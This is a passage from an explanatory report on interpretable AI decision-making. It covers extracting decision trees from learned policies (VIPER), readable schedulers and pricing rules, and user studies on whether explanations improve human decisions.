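The simplest way to imitate a network's policy is to record what it does and fit a tree to the record. This often fails when each decision affects later situations. One small mistake can take the tree into a situation that the network would never have reached and the record doesn't cover. An older method, DAgger, solves this by running the tree and labelling the situations it reaches with the actions the network would have taken.

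Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a measure of how much each decision matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each situation it reaches, with the action it takes.
2. Draw a sample from the record, favouring situations where a wrong action is costly, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the tree and record the situations it reaches.
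4. Label them with the network's actions and add them to the record.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The weight of a situation *x* in step 2 is

*w*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − min *Q*(*x*, *a*)

where *V*(*x*) is the value of the network's own action and min *Q*(*x*, *a*) is the value of the worst available action. Suppose a shop's network values ordering at 100 and waiting at 98 in an ordinary week, but at 100 and 60 just before a holiday. The weights are 2 and 40, so VIPER draws the holiday situation 20 times as often, and the tree is more likely to get it right. If a network outputs only probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms as the values.

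The formula bases the weight on the worst possible mistake. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 20, the weight is 80, even if the tree only confuses the first two.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem that shows why simple agreement with the best policy is a poor target. One policy matches the best policy in every situation except one, where it misses the crucial turn and so earns no reward. Another disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum reward. This is an extreme version of the earlier fidelity example, in which the surrogate with higher agreement lost more value.

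They tested VIPER on games and simulated control tasks:

| Task | Questions in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees matched the network on the first three tasks and scored 4% lower on the last. DAgger needed about ten times as many questions as VIPER for a perfect score in Atari Pong.

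*Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments* (Körner, Pasterk and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of VIPER to a simulated bakery that decides every few minutes which of three products to make, if any. The researchers trained a network, extracted a tree and pruned it by merging branches that made little difference. For a five-hour day, the tree had 11 levels and 62 actions. For a 14-hour day with perishable goods, it had 11 levels and 48 conditions. When the most expensive product was also the most popular, a tree with three conditions was enough. Under that tree, the bakery mostly made the expensive product and otherwise decided based on the stock of two products.

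The trees performed about as well as the network and better than "expert" rules, but the researchers had written those rules themselves, and an experienced baker might do better. The rules started production when stock fell below a minimum and raised the minimum in a busy period.

### Imitating schedulers

In *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, Li, Lan and Papka (2024) used a decision tree to imitate a network that chooses the next job to run on a supercomputer. They measured the average wait and the average slowdown, which is a job's total time divided by its running time. With 10 or 12 levels, the tree was at most 3% worse than the network on one set of jobs and 5% worse on another. Compared with first come, first served, the tree cut both measures by up to 70% on the first set and up to 36% on the second.

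This tree gives each waiting job a score based on its size, its requested running time and how busy the system is. The scheduler then runs the job with the highest score. A user who asks why their job wasn't chosen therefore needs to see the path through the tree and the score for both their own job and the job that ran.

The tree was also useful as a post-hoc explanation, whether or not it was used to schedule jobs. It helped the researchers find a mistake in how they had trained a network. They wanted to reduce average slowdown, which usually means running short jobs early. But one version of the reward included the time jobs had already waited, and the tree fitted to that network branched mainly on waiting time. The network had learned something close to first come, first served. A better reward reduced waits and slowdown by up to 66%.

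*Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a decision tree to imitate Decima, a learned scheduler for jobs with many dependent stages. The tree compares two or three stages at a time, using ten features from existing scheduling heuristics, such as the amount of work left in a job. The stage that wins the most comparisons runs next. When the tree compared stages in pairs, it chose the same stage as Decima about 92% of the time.

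Jobs finished in 192 seconds on average with this scheduler and in 199 seconds with Decima. But the researchers had also replaced Decima's method of allocating processing capacity with a rule that divides it equally among jobs. When they restored Decima's method, jobs took significantly longer, so the improvement seems to come from the allocation rule rather than the tree.

### Trees that are too large to read

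A tree with 384 questions can still produce an accurate log of each decision, and the path for one decision may be fairly short, but nobody can keep the whole procedure in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says of VIPER that a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Long paths can also contain many irrelevant conditions.

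Limiting the number of levels may not keep a tree readable. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endpoints, and one version of Hu and colleagues' tree was allowed 30 levels and 1,000 endpoints. They found that a few paths handled a large share of decisions, so a manager could learn the scheduler's usual behaviour from those paths. The manager would still know little about the unusual cases, which are often the ones that lead to complaints.

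Li and colleagues shrank their tree by training it only on situations with more than three jobs waiting. When the queue is shorter, the choice matters less, because any job left out will probably run soon. This made the tree up to 34% smaller on one set of jobs and 48% smaller on the other, while waits and slowdown rose by no more than 2%.

A developer can also accept a slightly worse result in exchange for a smaller tree. In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree needed 384 questions to reach the perfect score of 21 but only 63 to score 20, so it is worth fitting trees of several sizes and comparing their performance before choosing one. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance, so if a small VIPER tree does badly, another small tree might still do well.

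Some policies are hard to express as a tree of reasonable size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree extracted from a policy performs poorly when it approximates that policy poorly.

### Rare situations

A tree can pass ordinary tests and still fail in a rare situation. Bastani and colleagues' tree for simplified Pong had a perfect score, but when they used software to search for starting positions from which it could lose, they found one near the edge of the screen. The paddle moved back and forth there and could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake, so the imitation had introduced it.

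The researchers added a question at the top of the tree so that it selects a safer action in that region. The software then proved that the new tree never loses. Each of these checks took less than five seconds. Unlike most of the tree's branches, the new one has a known justification, which belongs in the design record.

Such proofs are much harder for neural networks. For five situations in Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the recommended action changed. The calculation took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For a comparable network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes in four situations and did not finish within an hour in the fifth. But proving that a policy never loses also requires an exact model of how the world responds to each action. The researchers had such a model for simplified Pong but not for the Atari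 version, and a hospital would not have one for its patients.

Hu and colleagues repaired their tree scheduler by retraining it on ten cases it had handled badly, using schedules from a simple fair-sharing rule. Completion times for these cases fell by 1% to 22%, while the average for the general workload rose only from 192 to 194 seconds. Retraining Decima on the same cases barely helped. However, this repair requires a better decision to copy, and the fair-sharing rule alone did about as well on these cases.

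Retraining a decision tree can also change its explanations. Körner and colleagues note that small changes in the training data can produce very different trees. A company that refits its tree every week could give two customers different reasons for the same decision, so it should compare the old and new trees before each release.

### Learning a tree from past decisions

A developer can skip the learned policy and compute a decision tree from records of past actions and their outcomes, but those records don't include what would have happened if other actions had been taken.

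A tempting solution is to sort past cases into the tree's endpoints and compare the average outcome of each action there. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, half the patients are healthy and half are sick. Doctors treated 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. The outcomes, where higher is better, are:

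| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sick | 0 | 0.2 |

The best tree with one question splits patients by whether they are sick and treats only the sick ones, for an average outcome of 0.6. Another tree splits patients by an irrelevant fact, such as whether they were born on an even date. In both halves, untreated patients have an average outcome of 0.9, because 90% of them were healthy, while treated patients average 0.26, because most were sick. The method therefore assigns no treatment to anyone and estimates an average outcome of 0.9, so it selects this tree over the correct one, even though the true average would be 0.5.

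Anyone could follow this tree, and a log of its steps would be perfectly faithful. Its recommendation would still harm every sick patient.

Amram, Dunn and Zhuo (2020) avoid the problem by estimating the missing outcomes before they build the tree. For each past case *i* and action *t*, they estimate the probability *p* that the case would receive that action and predict the outcome *ŷ* it would have. They then calculate a score:

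- Γ(*i*, *t*) = *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*)/*p* if *t* is the action the case received, where *y* is the recorded outcome
- Γ(*i*, *t*) = *ŷ* for every other action

Suppose both models give the same estimates for four patients. The predicted outcome is 5 in a regular bed and 7 in coronary care, and the estimated probabilities of those assignments are 0.25 and 0.75.

| Patient | Past action | Outcome | Score for regular bed | Score for coronary care |
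|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular bed | 6.0 | 5 + 1/0.25 = 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Coronary care | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7 + 0.6/0.75 = 7.8 |
| 3 | Coronary care | 6.7 | 5.0 | 7 − 0.3/0.75 = 6.6 |
| 4 | Coronary care | 7.3 | 5.0 | 7 + 0.3/0.75 = 7.4 |
| Average | | | 6.0 | 7.2 |

If these patients reach the same endpoint, the tree recommends coronary care, with an average score of 7.2 against 6.0. Patient 1's score of 9.0 is high because this patient also represents the three similar patients who did not get a regular bed. The scores are meaningful only as averages over many patients, so 9.0 is not a believable forecast for patient 1.

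Statisticians call this score doubly robust. With enough data, its average is accurate if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated probabilities are right. The average can be inaccurate if both are wrong, or if doctors based their decisions on something the records omit. Very small probabilities also magnify prediction errors. At *p* = 0.01, an error of 1 changes a patient's score by 100.

With the scores in place, the computer can easily find the best action for each endpoint by adding up the scores for each action and comparing the totals. Choosing the questions is harder. Many programs pick one question at a time and never change it. Amram and colleagues repeatedly adjust one part of the tree while keeping the rest fixed, and report better results than with trees built one question at a time. Jo and colleagues describe the whole tree as an integer program, so a solver can prove that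 no other tree of the same depth has a higher estimated value.

### Selecting whole rules

Drissi and colleagues also start from estimated outcomes, but their method, COAT, selects complete rules instead of individual questions. For airline seats, a candidate rule might set the upgrade price at $650 for tickets bought within seven days of a weekday morning flight. The value *r* of a rule is the total estimated revenue from the past bookings it covers. COAT chooses the set of rules with the highest total value, subject to two main conditions: each past booking must fall under exactly one chosen rule, and the number of rules must stay within a limit.

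Suppose a rule charging everyone $50 would earn $100,000, one charging early bookers $40 would earn $55,000, and one charging late bookers $70 would earn $65,000. With a limit of two rules, COAT selects the early and late rules, which together earn $120,000. With a limit of one, it has to charge everyone $50, which earns $20,000 less.

There are usually too many candidate rules to list. COAT therefore starts with a few, solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of rules, and looks for a new rule with a positive value of

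*r* − (sum of *λ* over the bookings it covers + *μ*)

*λ* is the value the current solution assigns to a booking, and *μ* is the penalty for using up one of the permitted rules. The algorithm adds rules until it finds no more improvements or reaches a set limit, then makes a final selection in which each rule is either included or left out. The developers can forbid certain combinations of conditions or require prices to rise as departure approaches.

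The airline allowed at most 50 rules per market. The researchers trained the model that estimates purchases on about 43 million transactions, including data on loyalty status and past spending, but the rules use only a few facts, such as the route, the flight time and how early the customer booked. The airline can therefore tell a customer exactly which rule set the price. Explaining to an analyst why that rule sets a price of $650 instead of $600 requires a post-hoc explanation of the purchase model.

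Drissi and colleagues measured the 6.9% rise in revenue in the airline's pilot against the airline's existing prices. They did not compare COAT with a policy that could choose a separate price for every booking, so the pilot does not show how much revenue the limit of 50 rules cost. Revenue per booking rose by only 0.5% in the first six weeks but by 8.9% in the next eleven, as the airline tried new prices and retrained the models each week.

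The new prices had no history, so the positivity assumption failed for them, and the team had to rely on predicted outcomes alone. If a booking has a combination of facts that never appeared in the data, COAT uses a default action or the rule for the most similar past bookings. The log should record when this happens, because no rule was designed for that customer.

### Readable rules for optimization problems

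An organization that wants something simpler than its optimizer can replace it with a small decision tree, using the earlier framework by Goerigk and Hartisch. Each branch of the tree ends in a complete plan. For example, a delivery firm might have one fixed route for weekday mornings and another for weekends.

*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (Goerigk, Hartisch and colleagues, 2024) makes these rules more flexible by having their endpoints specify only the main features of a plan. In an example based on Chicago's streets, a small tree uses the day and time to choose which of the city's eleven districts a driver should pass through, and in what order. The driver chooses the streets. For a company's investment budget, the tree could set the amounts for marketing, production and research, and let the managers choose the projects.

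To find the tree, the method minimises

Σ [lowest cost of any plan in past case *j* that has the features the tree prescribes for case *j*]

Suppose one street through a district takes 10 minutes on Monday and 14 on Tuesday, while a parallel street takes 14 and then 10. If the tree prescribes the same street for both days, the two trips take 24 minutes in total. If it prescribes only the district, they take 20 minutes when the driver picks the faster street each day and 28 when the driver picks the slower one. The formula always uses the time for the best choice, so the real saving depends on whether the driver knows which street is faster that day.

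Goerigk and colleagues report better solutions with this approach than with trees that prescribe complete plans, but the explanation covers less. For example, "It is a weekday rush hour, so go through these four districts" explains the general route but not any particular turn.

The readable rules in Baswapuram and colleagues (2026) had an optimality gap of 1–2% and ran 28 to 69 times as fast as the solver. On average, the explanations cited 4.5 of the nine inputs. For a firm that could deliver its goods for €10 million a year with optimal plans, a 1–2% gap would add €100,000 to €200,000 a year. The firm can weigh that cost against faster planning and the time its staff now spend answering questions about routes.

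### Searching for a program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on the same principle as FunSearch, which produced the packing heuristics c12 and c14. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a heuristic for scheduling jobs in its data centres, and reported that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google also praised the code for being readable, which helps engineers find and correct faults in production without retraining a model.

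A program search scores programs only on the cases and the measure of success it uses. If the jobs in a data centre change, a heuristic that did well on last year's jobs may do worse. As c12 and c14 showed, readable code can also lack a known justification, so engineers should look for one before they use the heuristic.

A language model can help describe a complicated program. EvoSpeak, a system that evolves scheduling rules, uses one to translate the rules into plain language. The rules have a built-in explanation, but the translation is a post-hoc one because the scheduler runs only the rules. The translation may omit an exception or give a plausible reason unrelated to why a rule works.

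An engineer can test the description by giving it to a programmer who has not seen the original code. The programmer writes a new program from the description alone, and the engineer compares the two programs' decisions and results on stored cases. Differences show where the description is incomplete or wrong. If the new program performs about as well, the company can run it instead of the original, and the description then states the steps the program follows to make decisions.

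## What people understand and do with each kind of explanation

A programmer who can rebuild a scheduling rule from its description has clearly understood it. Most people who receive recommendations don't write code, so researchers need other ways to find out what these people learn from an explanation and whether it improves their decisions.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to test it | How the result can mislead |
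|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Show people a new case and ask what the system will recommend | Common sense may be enough to guess the answer |
| Error detection | Include wrong recommendations and count how often people overrule them | People who distrust every recommendation will also overrule the wrong ones |
| Joint decision | Compare the decisions of people who have the explanation with those of people who have only the recommendation | A better average can hide harm in rare cases |
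| Time | Record how long each decision takes | A quick answer may be a careless one |
| Self-reported trust | Ask people how much they trust or understand the system | People can trust a system that is wrong |

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between people who have it and people who don't, and applies this measure to two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they were spotting deceptive texts. When people judged the sentiment of a text, the explanations offered almost no useful information beyond what they were already using. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

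Surveys about trust are easier to run than studies of decisions, but trust can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a model recommends one of two kinds of bed for each patient and is right for 80 of 100 patients. Nurses follow it for 70 of those 80 and overrule it for 15 of the other 20, so 85 patients get the right bed. If a persuasive explanation then leads the nurses to follow every recommendation, only 80 patients get the right bed.

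### Self-ratings and actual understanding

People are also poor judges of how much an explanation has taught them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four networks to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, hunting energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the networks' decisions and asked what each network's goal was. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

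| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the network did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of the rewards the network expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did little better than chance with the sentence. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With the video, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. People did second best with the reward summary but rated it lowest. Most of its success came from one goal, losing a life, because only the network with that goal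 predicted negative rewards.

The highlighted images are a form of feature attribution. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that networks rely on different parts of the screen for a given goal than people think matter, so even an accurate image can lead people to the wrong goal.

The task favoured explanations that show what happens over time, since a goal is hard to infer from a single action. Some participants also found the instructions confusing. Even so, the mismatch between ratings and results is a good reason to doubt studies that collect only ratings.

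*Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines goodwill payments, which a car manufacturer makes towards a customer's repair costs. A learned model recommends how much to contribute to labour and parts, and human assessors decide. In a survey, 23 employees compared four ways of presenting SHAP scores for the recommendations. About half preferred a text version that included some of the decision logic. The median answer was "agree" to statements that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the recommendation and would help them finish faster. The survey did not test whether they made better or faster decisions.

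Employees preferred explanations based on feature importance, although the researchers had expected them to favour rule-based ones because the company already used rules for these payments. Haas and colleagues suspect that the rule system had become too complex to interpret after a decade of use. If so, a readable procedure can become unreadable as people add to it. The researchers also acknowledge that employees may have viewed the new system more favourably because they were involved in its design, and that greater trust could lead to over-reliance.

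### Plans that follow a familiar heuristic

Formal criteria such as length and irrelevant conditions can rule out a bad log, but they don't show how people think about a plan. Researchers can study this by asking people to solve planning problems and explain their choices.

*Cognitive Strategies and Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Ibs, 2026) describes the Furniture Factory, a task in which players with a limited stock of materials choose which furniture to build for the highest profit. In one study, people explained their decisions aloud as they played. In another, they explained them after making a sequence of decisions. The researchers turned the strategies people described into formal heuristics and compared these with the choices of a larger group. Ibs, Ott and colleagues published the first results in 2024.

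Ott (2025), in *Explaining Decisions*, reports that 87% of the decisions in the larger group matched at least one heuristic. Some matches may be coincidences, because a decision counted as a match if it fitted any heuristic on the list. Players usually found satisfactory plans but had trouble finding or recognising the best one. People may therefore need an explanation even when a solver gives them the best plan.

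Both researchers used these heuristics to explain plans. In 2025, Ibs and Rothkopf published a method that builds explanations from the kinds of statements people had made in the studies. Ott's program, SimplifEx, simplifies a planning problem and then gives a step-by-step rationale for the optimal plan. It also shows when one option dominates another. For example, if a stool needs as much of every material as a chair but earns less, there is no reason to build stools.

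These rationales use the language of heuristics, but they are post-hoc explanations if a solver found the plan by another method. Ibs tested the rationales on plans made by people and found that the rationales captured the decisions well and resembled human explanations. Testing whether the rationales help readers use or correct a solver's plan would require a separate experiment.

People also seem to find a finished plan easier to understand when it looks like the result of a simple heuristic. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good solutions to packing problems with four to six bins and seven to nine items. After first solving seven problems themselves, the participants chose which solution in each pair was easier to understand.

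The researchers compared each solution with a greedy one, which fills the largest bin first and always adds the largest item that fits. Suppose there are bins of 12 and 8 units and items of 8, 5, 4 and 3. The greedy solution puts the 8 and the 4 in the large bin and the 5 and the 3 in the small one. Another solution puts the 8 in the small bin and everything else in the large one. Both solutions fill the bins exactly, but they place three of the four items in different bins.

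They also measured how well the display sorted bins and items by size, and how simple each bin's contents were. A bin was simple if it held few items and was almost full or almost empty. The table shows what happened when one solution was one standard deviation more complex than the other. When both solutions were equally complex, people chose the one on the right about 45% of the time.

| Source of complexity | Odds ratio for choosing the more complex solution (95% confidence interval) | Fall in the probability of choosing it |
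|---|---|---|
| Further from the greedy solution | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 7.6 percentage points |
| Less simple bin contents | 0.79 (0.70–0.90) | 5.7 percentage points |
| Less ordered display | 0.69 (0.62–0.77) | 8.8 percentage points |

The three properties, together with a measure of how closely the display resembled a diagonal line, explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. Most of the remaining variation was probably not random, since 64 of the 73 participants chose consistently across linked pairs.

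People decided about 4% faster, or roughly 0.3 seconds on a typical decision, for each standard deviation of difference in closeness to the greedy solution. Differences in order and bin contents had no reliable effect on speed, although all three properties had been associated with faster decisions in an earlier exploratory study. Webcam recordings of where people looked showed no reliable effect either.

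Sorting the display is an easy improvement because it leaves the plan unchanged. An optimizer could also break ties between equally good plans by choosing the one closest to the greedy solution. But the study measured what people found easier to understand, which may partly reflect a preference for tidy pictures. It also used small problems and online participants with no particular expertise, so professional planners might respond differently.

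A familiar-looking plan can also mislead. The solver in this experiment did not build its plans greedily, so a planner who assumes it did may wrongly expect it to follow the same rule next time.

### When people can see how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two facts about each apartment or all eight. Some people saw its formula, while others saw only its output. Everyone saw the same apartments and price predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

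People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow them more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model's predictions for them were far too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these predictions than people who could not.

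The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartments were unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. In the third experiment, people estimated each price before they saw the model. Those shown the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd combination of rooms.

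These experiments involved predictions rather than recommended actions, and a formula with eight terms is harder to understand than a tree with three questions. Still, the results suggest two precautions for explaining a heuristic. The explanation can include unusual facts that the heuristic ignored, as the explanation of the checkpoint tree did with the intelligence report about the Toyota. The organization can also ask users for their own judgment before showing them the recommendation.

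Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, compared a plain description of the path through a decision tree with an explanation that also addressed what the reader might expect.

In one example, a decision tree predicts that a child with good current childcare will get priority for a childcare place. This may surprise a reader, because such children are more likely to go on the waiting list. The fuller explanation mentions that expectation, then adds that among children of average health whose parents have challenging jobs, those with good current childcare almost always get priority.

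People rated the fuller explanations at least as highly as the plain path for completeness, for helping them understand the system's reasoning and for encouraging them to act on the prediction. They especially valued the fuller explanations when they had expected a different result. In a second study, of heart disease risk, people could choose follow-up questions. Whatever goal the researchers set, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a particular different prediction. Both studies collected opinions, so they can guide how explanations are worded but don't show that explanations improve decisions.

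### Three explanations of a loan model

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, measured decisions as well as opinions. They asked 179 people to accept or reject four loan applications, advised by a learned model that was right about two and wrong about two. Participants decided once after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. Each person received one of three kinds of explanation: feature scores from LIME, an anchor (an if-then rule) or a counterfactual.

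All participants saw the same model, but the researchers told half of them that it was 96% accurate and the other half that it was 63% accurate. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of four.

| Explanation | Told 96%: before → after | Told 63%: before → after | Satisfaction, told 96% / told 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 | 3.66 / 3.39 |
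| If-then rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 | 3.80 / 3.61 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84 | 3.41 / 3.19 |

People liked the rules best, but the rules did not significantly improve their decisions. Counterfactuals received the lowest satisfaction ratings but were the only explanations that significantly improved decisions, adding an average of 0.31 correct decisions across the two groups. Most of that improvement came from people who believed the model was 63% accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that these participants examined the explanations more critically.

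This result is weak evidence for counterfactuals because at least one of the figures behind it must be wrong. After seeing the counterfactuals, the group that heard 63% reportedly agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 out of four applications and made an average of 2.84 correct decisions. But the model was wrong about two applications, so people who disagreed with it on an average of only 0.52 could have averaged at most 2.52 correct decisions.

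The signs of over-reliance are clearer. Before seeing any explanation, all six groups agreed with the model on more than three of the four applications on average, although it was right about only two. Feature scores reduced agreement by 0.27 applications but did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions. An organization that measured only agreement would have missed the lack of significant improvement, because people can also disagree with a model when it is right.

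*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimizer's results with people who were tuning six settings for cooking eggs. As the title indicates, explanations made a difference but their format did not. Some kinds of explanation may still help more than others, because feature scores, rules and counterfactuals give people different information, whereas a change of format can present the same information in another way.

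### Predicting what a learned policy will do

Researchers often ask people to predict the next move of a policy that makes a series of decisions. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this for teams of learned agents. People saw a map on which the team had failed to complete a task, with an explanation of the conditions it had not met. They then used the explanation to predict what would happen on a second map. Other questions were about which tasks might come next.

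People answered more questions correctly with the new explanations than with a baseline that described each agent's behaviour separately. The new explanations also showed how the agents depended on one another and which events were uncertain. People rated them higher even though they were more complex, so ratings and performance do sometimes agree.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of agents in a simulated rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The method fits a surrogate tree to an agent's behaviour, finds the path through the tree for the current decision, and uses a language model to turn that path into an explanation in ordinary language.

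In the experiment, 29 people watched an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. The table compares the reworded path with the alternatives.

| Alternative | Odds of a correct prediction with the reworded path |
|---|---|
| Literal text of the path | 18.1 times as high |
| Language model's explanation based on examples of the agent's behaviour | 14.2 times as high |
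| No explanation | 4.0 times as high |
| Explanation by a human expert | No significant difference |

If people predict correctly half the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of four would raise that to 80%. The ratios also suggest that people did worse with the literal path than with no explanation, although the researchers did not set out to test this. The sample was small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

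The reworded explanations probably helped because they added the agent's likely aim. A path may list several rooms and whether the agent has explored them. If the agent checks only for unexplored rooms and ignores rubble it can see, a language model can infer that it is exploring, and a reader can use that to predict its next move.

People's preferences again didn't match how accurately they predicted. They liked the explanations based on examples about as much as the reworded paths, but predicted far less accurately with the examples. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably identify false statements in the explanations, so an organization that uses a language model to reword a log can't rely on readers to catch the model's mistakes.

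### Comparing built-in and post-hoc explanations

Few experiments compare built-in and post-hoc explanations on the same task. The rescue experiment comes closest, because the literal path has the same form as a heuristic's log. But the path came from a surrogate tree, so both versions were post-hoc explanations. The result suggests that wording matters a great deal, but it does not show that people understand learned models better than heuristics. The apartment experiments compared a visible formula with a black box, but no participant received a post-hoc explanation.

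User studies of any kind are also uncommon in some areas. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

A direct comparison would give every group the same recommendations, as the apartment experiments did with their predictions. For example, researchers could show the Michigan heart tree's recommendations to three groups of doctors. One group would also see the log, another would also see SHAP scores for the same tree, and the third would see only the recommendations. The doctors would decide where to send each patient, including some for whom the tree was wrong, and then predict what the tree would recommend for new patients. Any reliable difference between the groups would come from the explanations.

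A hospital choosing between the tree and a neural network would need a second experiment, because the two systems also make different mistakes. It could give one group of doctors the tree with its log and another the network with SHAP scores, then compare how many patients each group sends to the right bed and how long the decisions take. Doctors might catch more errors with the tree but still do better overall with the network if the network makes fewer errors.

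## How to choose between a readable procedure and an explained model

A hospital can choose between the heart tree and a neural network in five steps:

1. Build a readable procedure as a baseline.
2. Measure how much better the learned model does on the outcome that matters.
3. Find out who needs an explanation and what they will do with it.
4. Check what the law requires.
5. Compare the value of the extra performance with the value of readability.

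Each step can settle the choice. If the tree does as well as the network, the hospital has no reason to use the network and then try to explain it. If the law requires something that no explanation of the network can provide, the network's extra accuracy no longer matters.

### Build a baseline

The hospital should try several readable procedures, such as a fast-and-frugal tree, a tally and a short weighted sum, and test them on cases it did not use to build them. It should also record how well its doctors do without them.

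INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article for managers, recommends using the simple model if the difference in performance is insignificant. This advice needs care when the test is small, because a small test can miss an important difference. If two models are each right about 80% of the time on 200 test cases, a gap of three percentage points between them could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the less accurate model will make 300 more errors in every 10,000 decisions.

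### How large the gap tends to be

In 2020, Katsikopoulos and three colleagues compared tallying and fast-and-frugal trees with CART, a standard program for building classification trees. They used 64 tasks with a median of 904 cases and 19 cues. They found that each heuristic was only about half a percentage point less accurate than CART overall. CART did better than the heuristics on easy tasks, where errors were rare, but worse on hard ones.

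A gap of half a percentage point matters more when errors are rare. If CART is wrong in 2% of cases and a heuristic in 2.5%, the heuristic makes 25% more errors. If the figures are 30% and 30.5%, it makes less than 2% more.

CART dates from 1984, and many later methods are stronger. The INSEAD article describes a comparison of readable and black-box models on nearly 100 classification datasets, in areas such as pricing, medical diagnosis and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of them, a readable model could replace the black box without loss of accuracy; on the rest, it was less accurate. The article adds that simple methods tend to work well when data are noisy, which fits the heuristics' better results on hard tasks.

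Learned models have a clear advantage with images, audio and video. Nobody can write three questions about the pixels of a chest X-ray that would find a tumour. The Michigan heart tree avoids this problem because a doctor has already read the electrocardiogram and judged whether the ST segment changed. A hospital that wants a computer to read the raw trace will probably need a learned model for that step, but it can still use a readable rule to decide what to do with the result.

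All these comparisons concern classification, where researchers can look up the correct answer. There is much less evidence on recommended actions, where no one can look up how the alternatives would have turned out. The readable schedulers and planning rules described earlier usually lost between 0% and 5%, but their developers chose the test problems.

### Measure the outcome that matters

Accuracy can rank models in the wrong order. *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions for interpretable decision strategies* (Gadzinski and Castello, 2022) compared models on 4,445 short-term loans in the UK, 29% of which ended in default. The table converts the models' error rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 applicants. The last column is an added calculation that counts each wrongly refused borrower as 1 and each default as 5.

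| Model | Accuracy | Good borrowers refused | Defaulters accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal tree with five questions | 72.6% | 170 | 106 | 700 |
| Same tree, reordered and with extra questions | 76.6% | 70 | 168 | 910 |
| Average of ten neural networks | 78.8% | 75 | 138 | 765 |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 60 | 154 | 830 |

The paper describes its two error rates inconsistently, so these counts use the only reading that fits its accuracy figures.

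The plain tree is the least accurate of the four models but has the lowest cost. It stays cheapest as long as a default costs more than about three times as much as a wrong refusal. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other models, because Gadzinski and Castello chose the tree to balance the two kinds of error. The regression might beat the tree if the lender raised the score an applicant needs. The lender should therefore tune every model to the same costs before comparing them.

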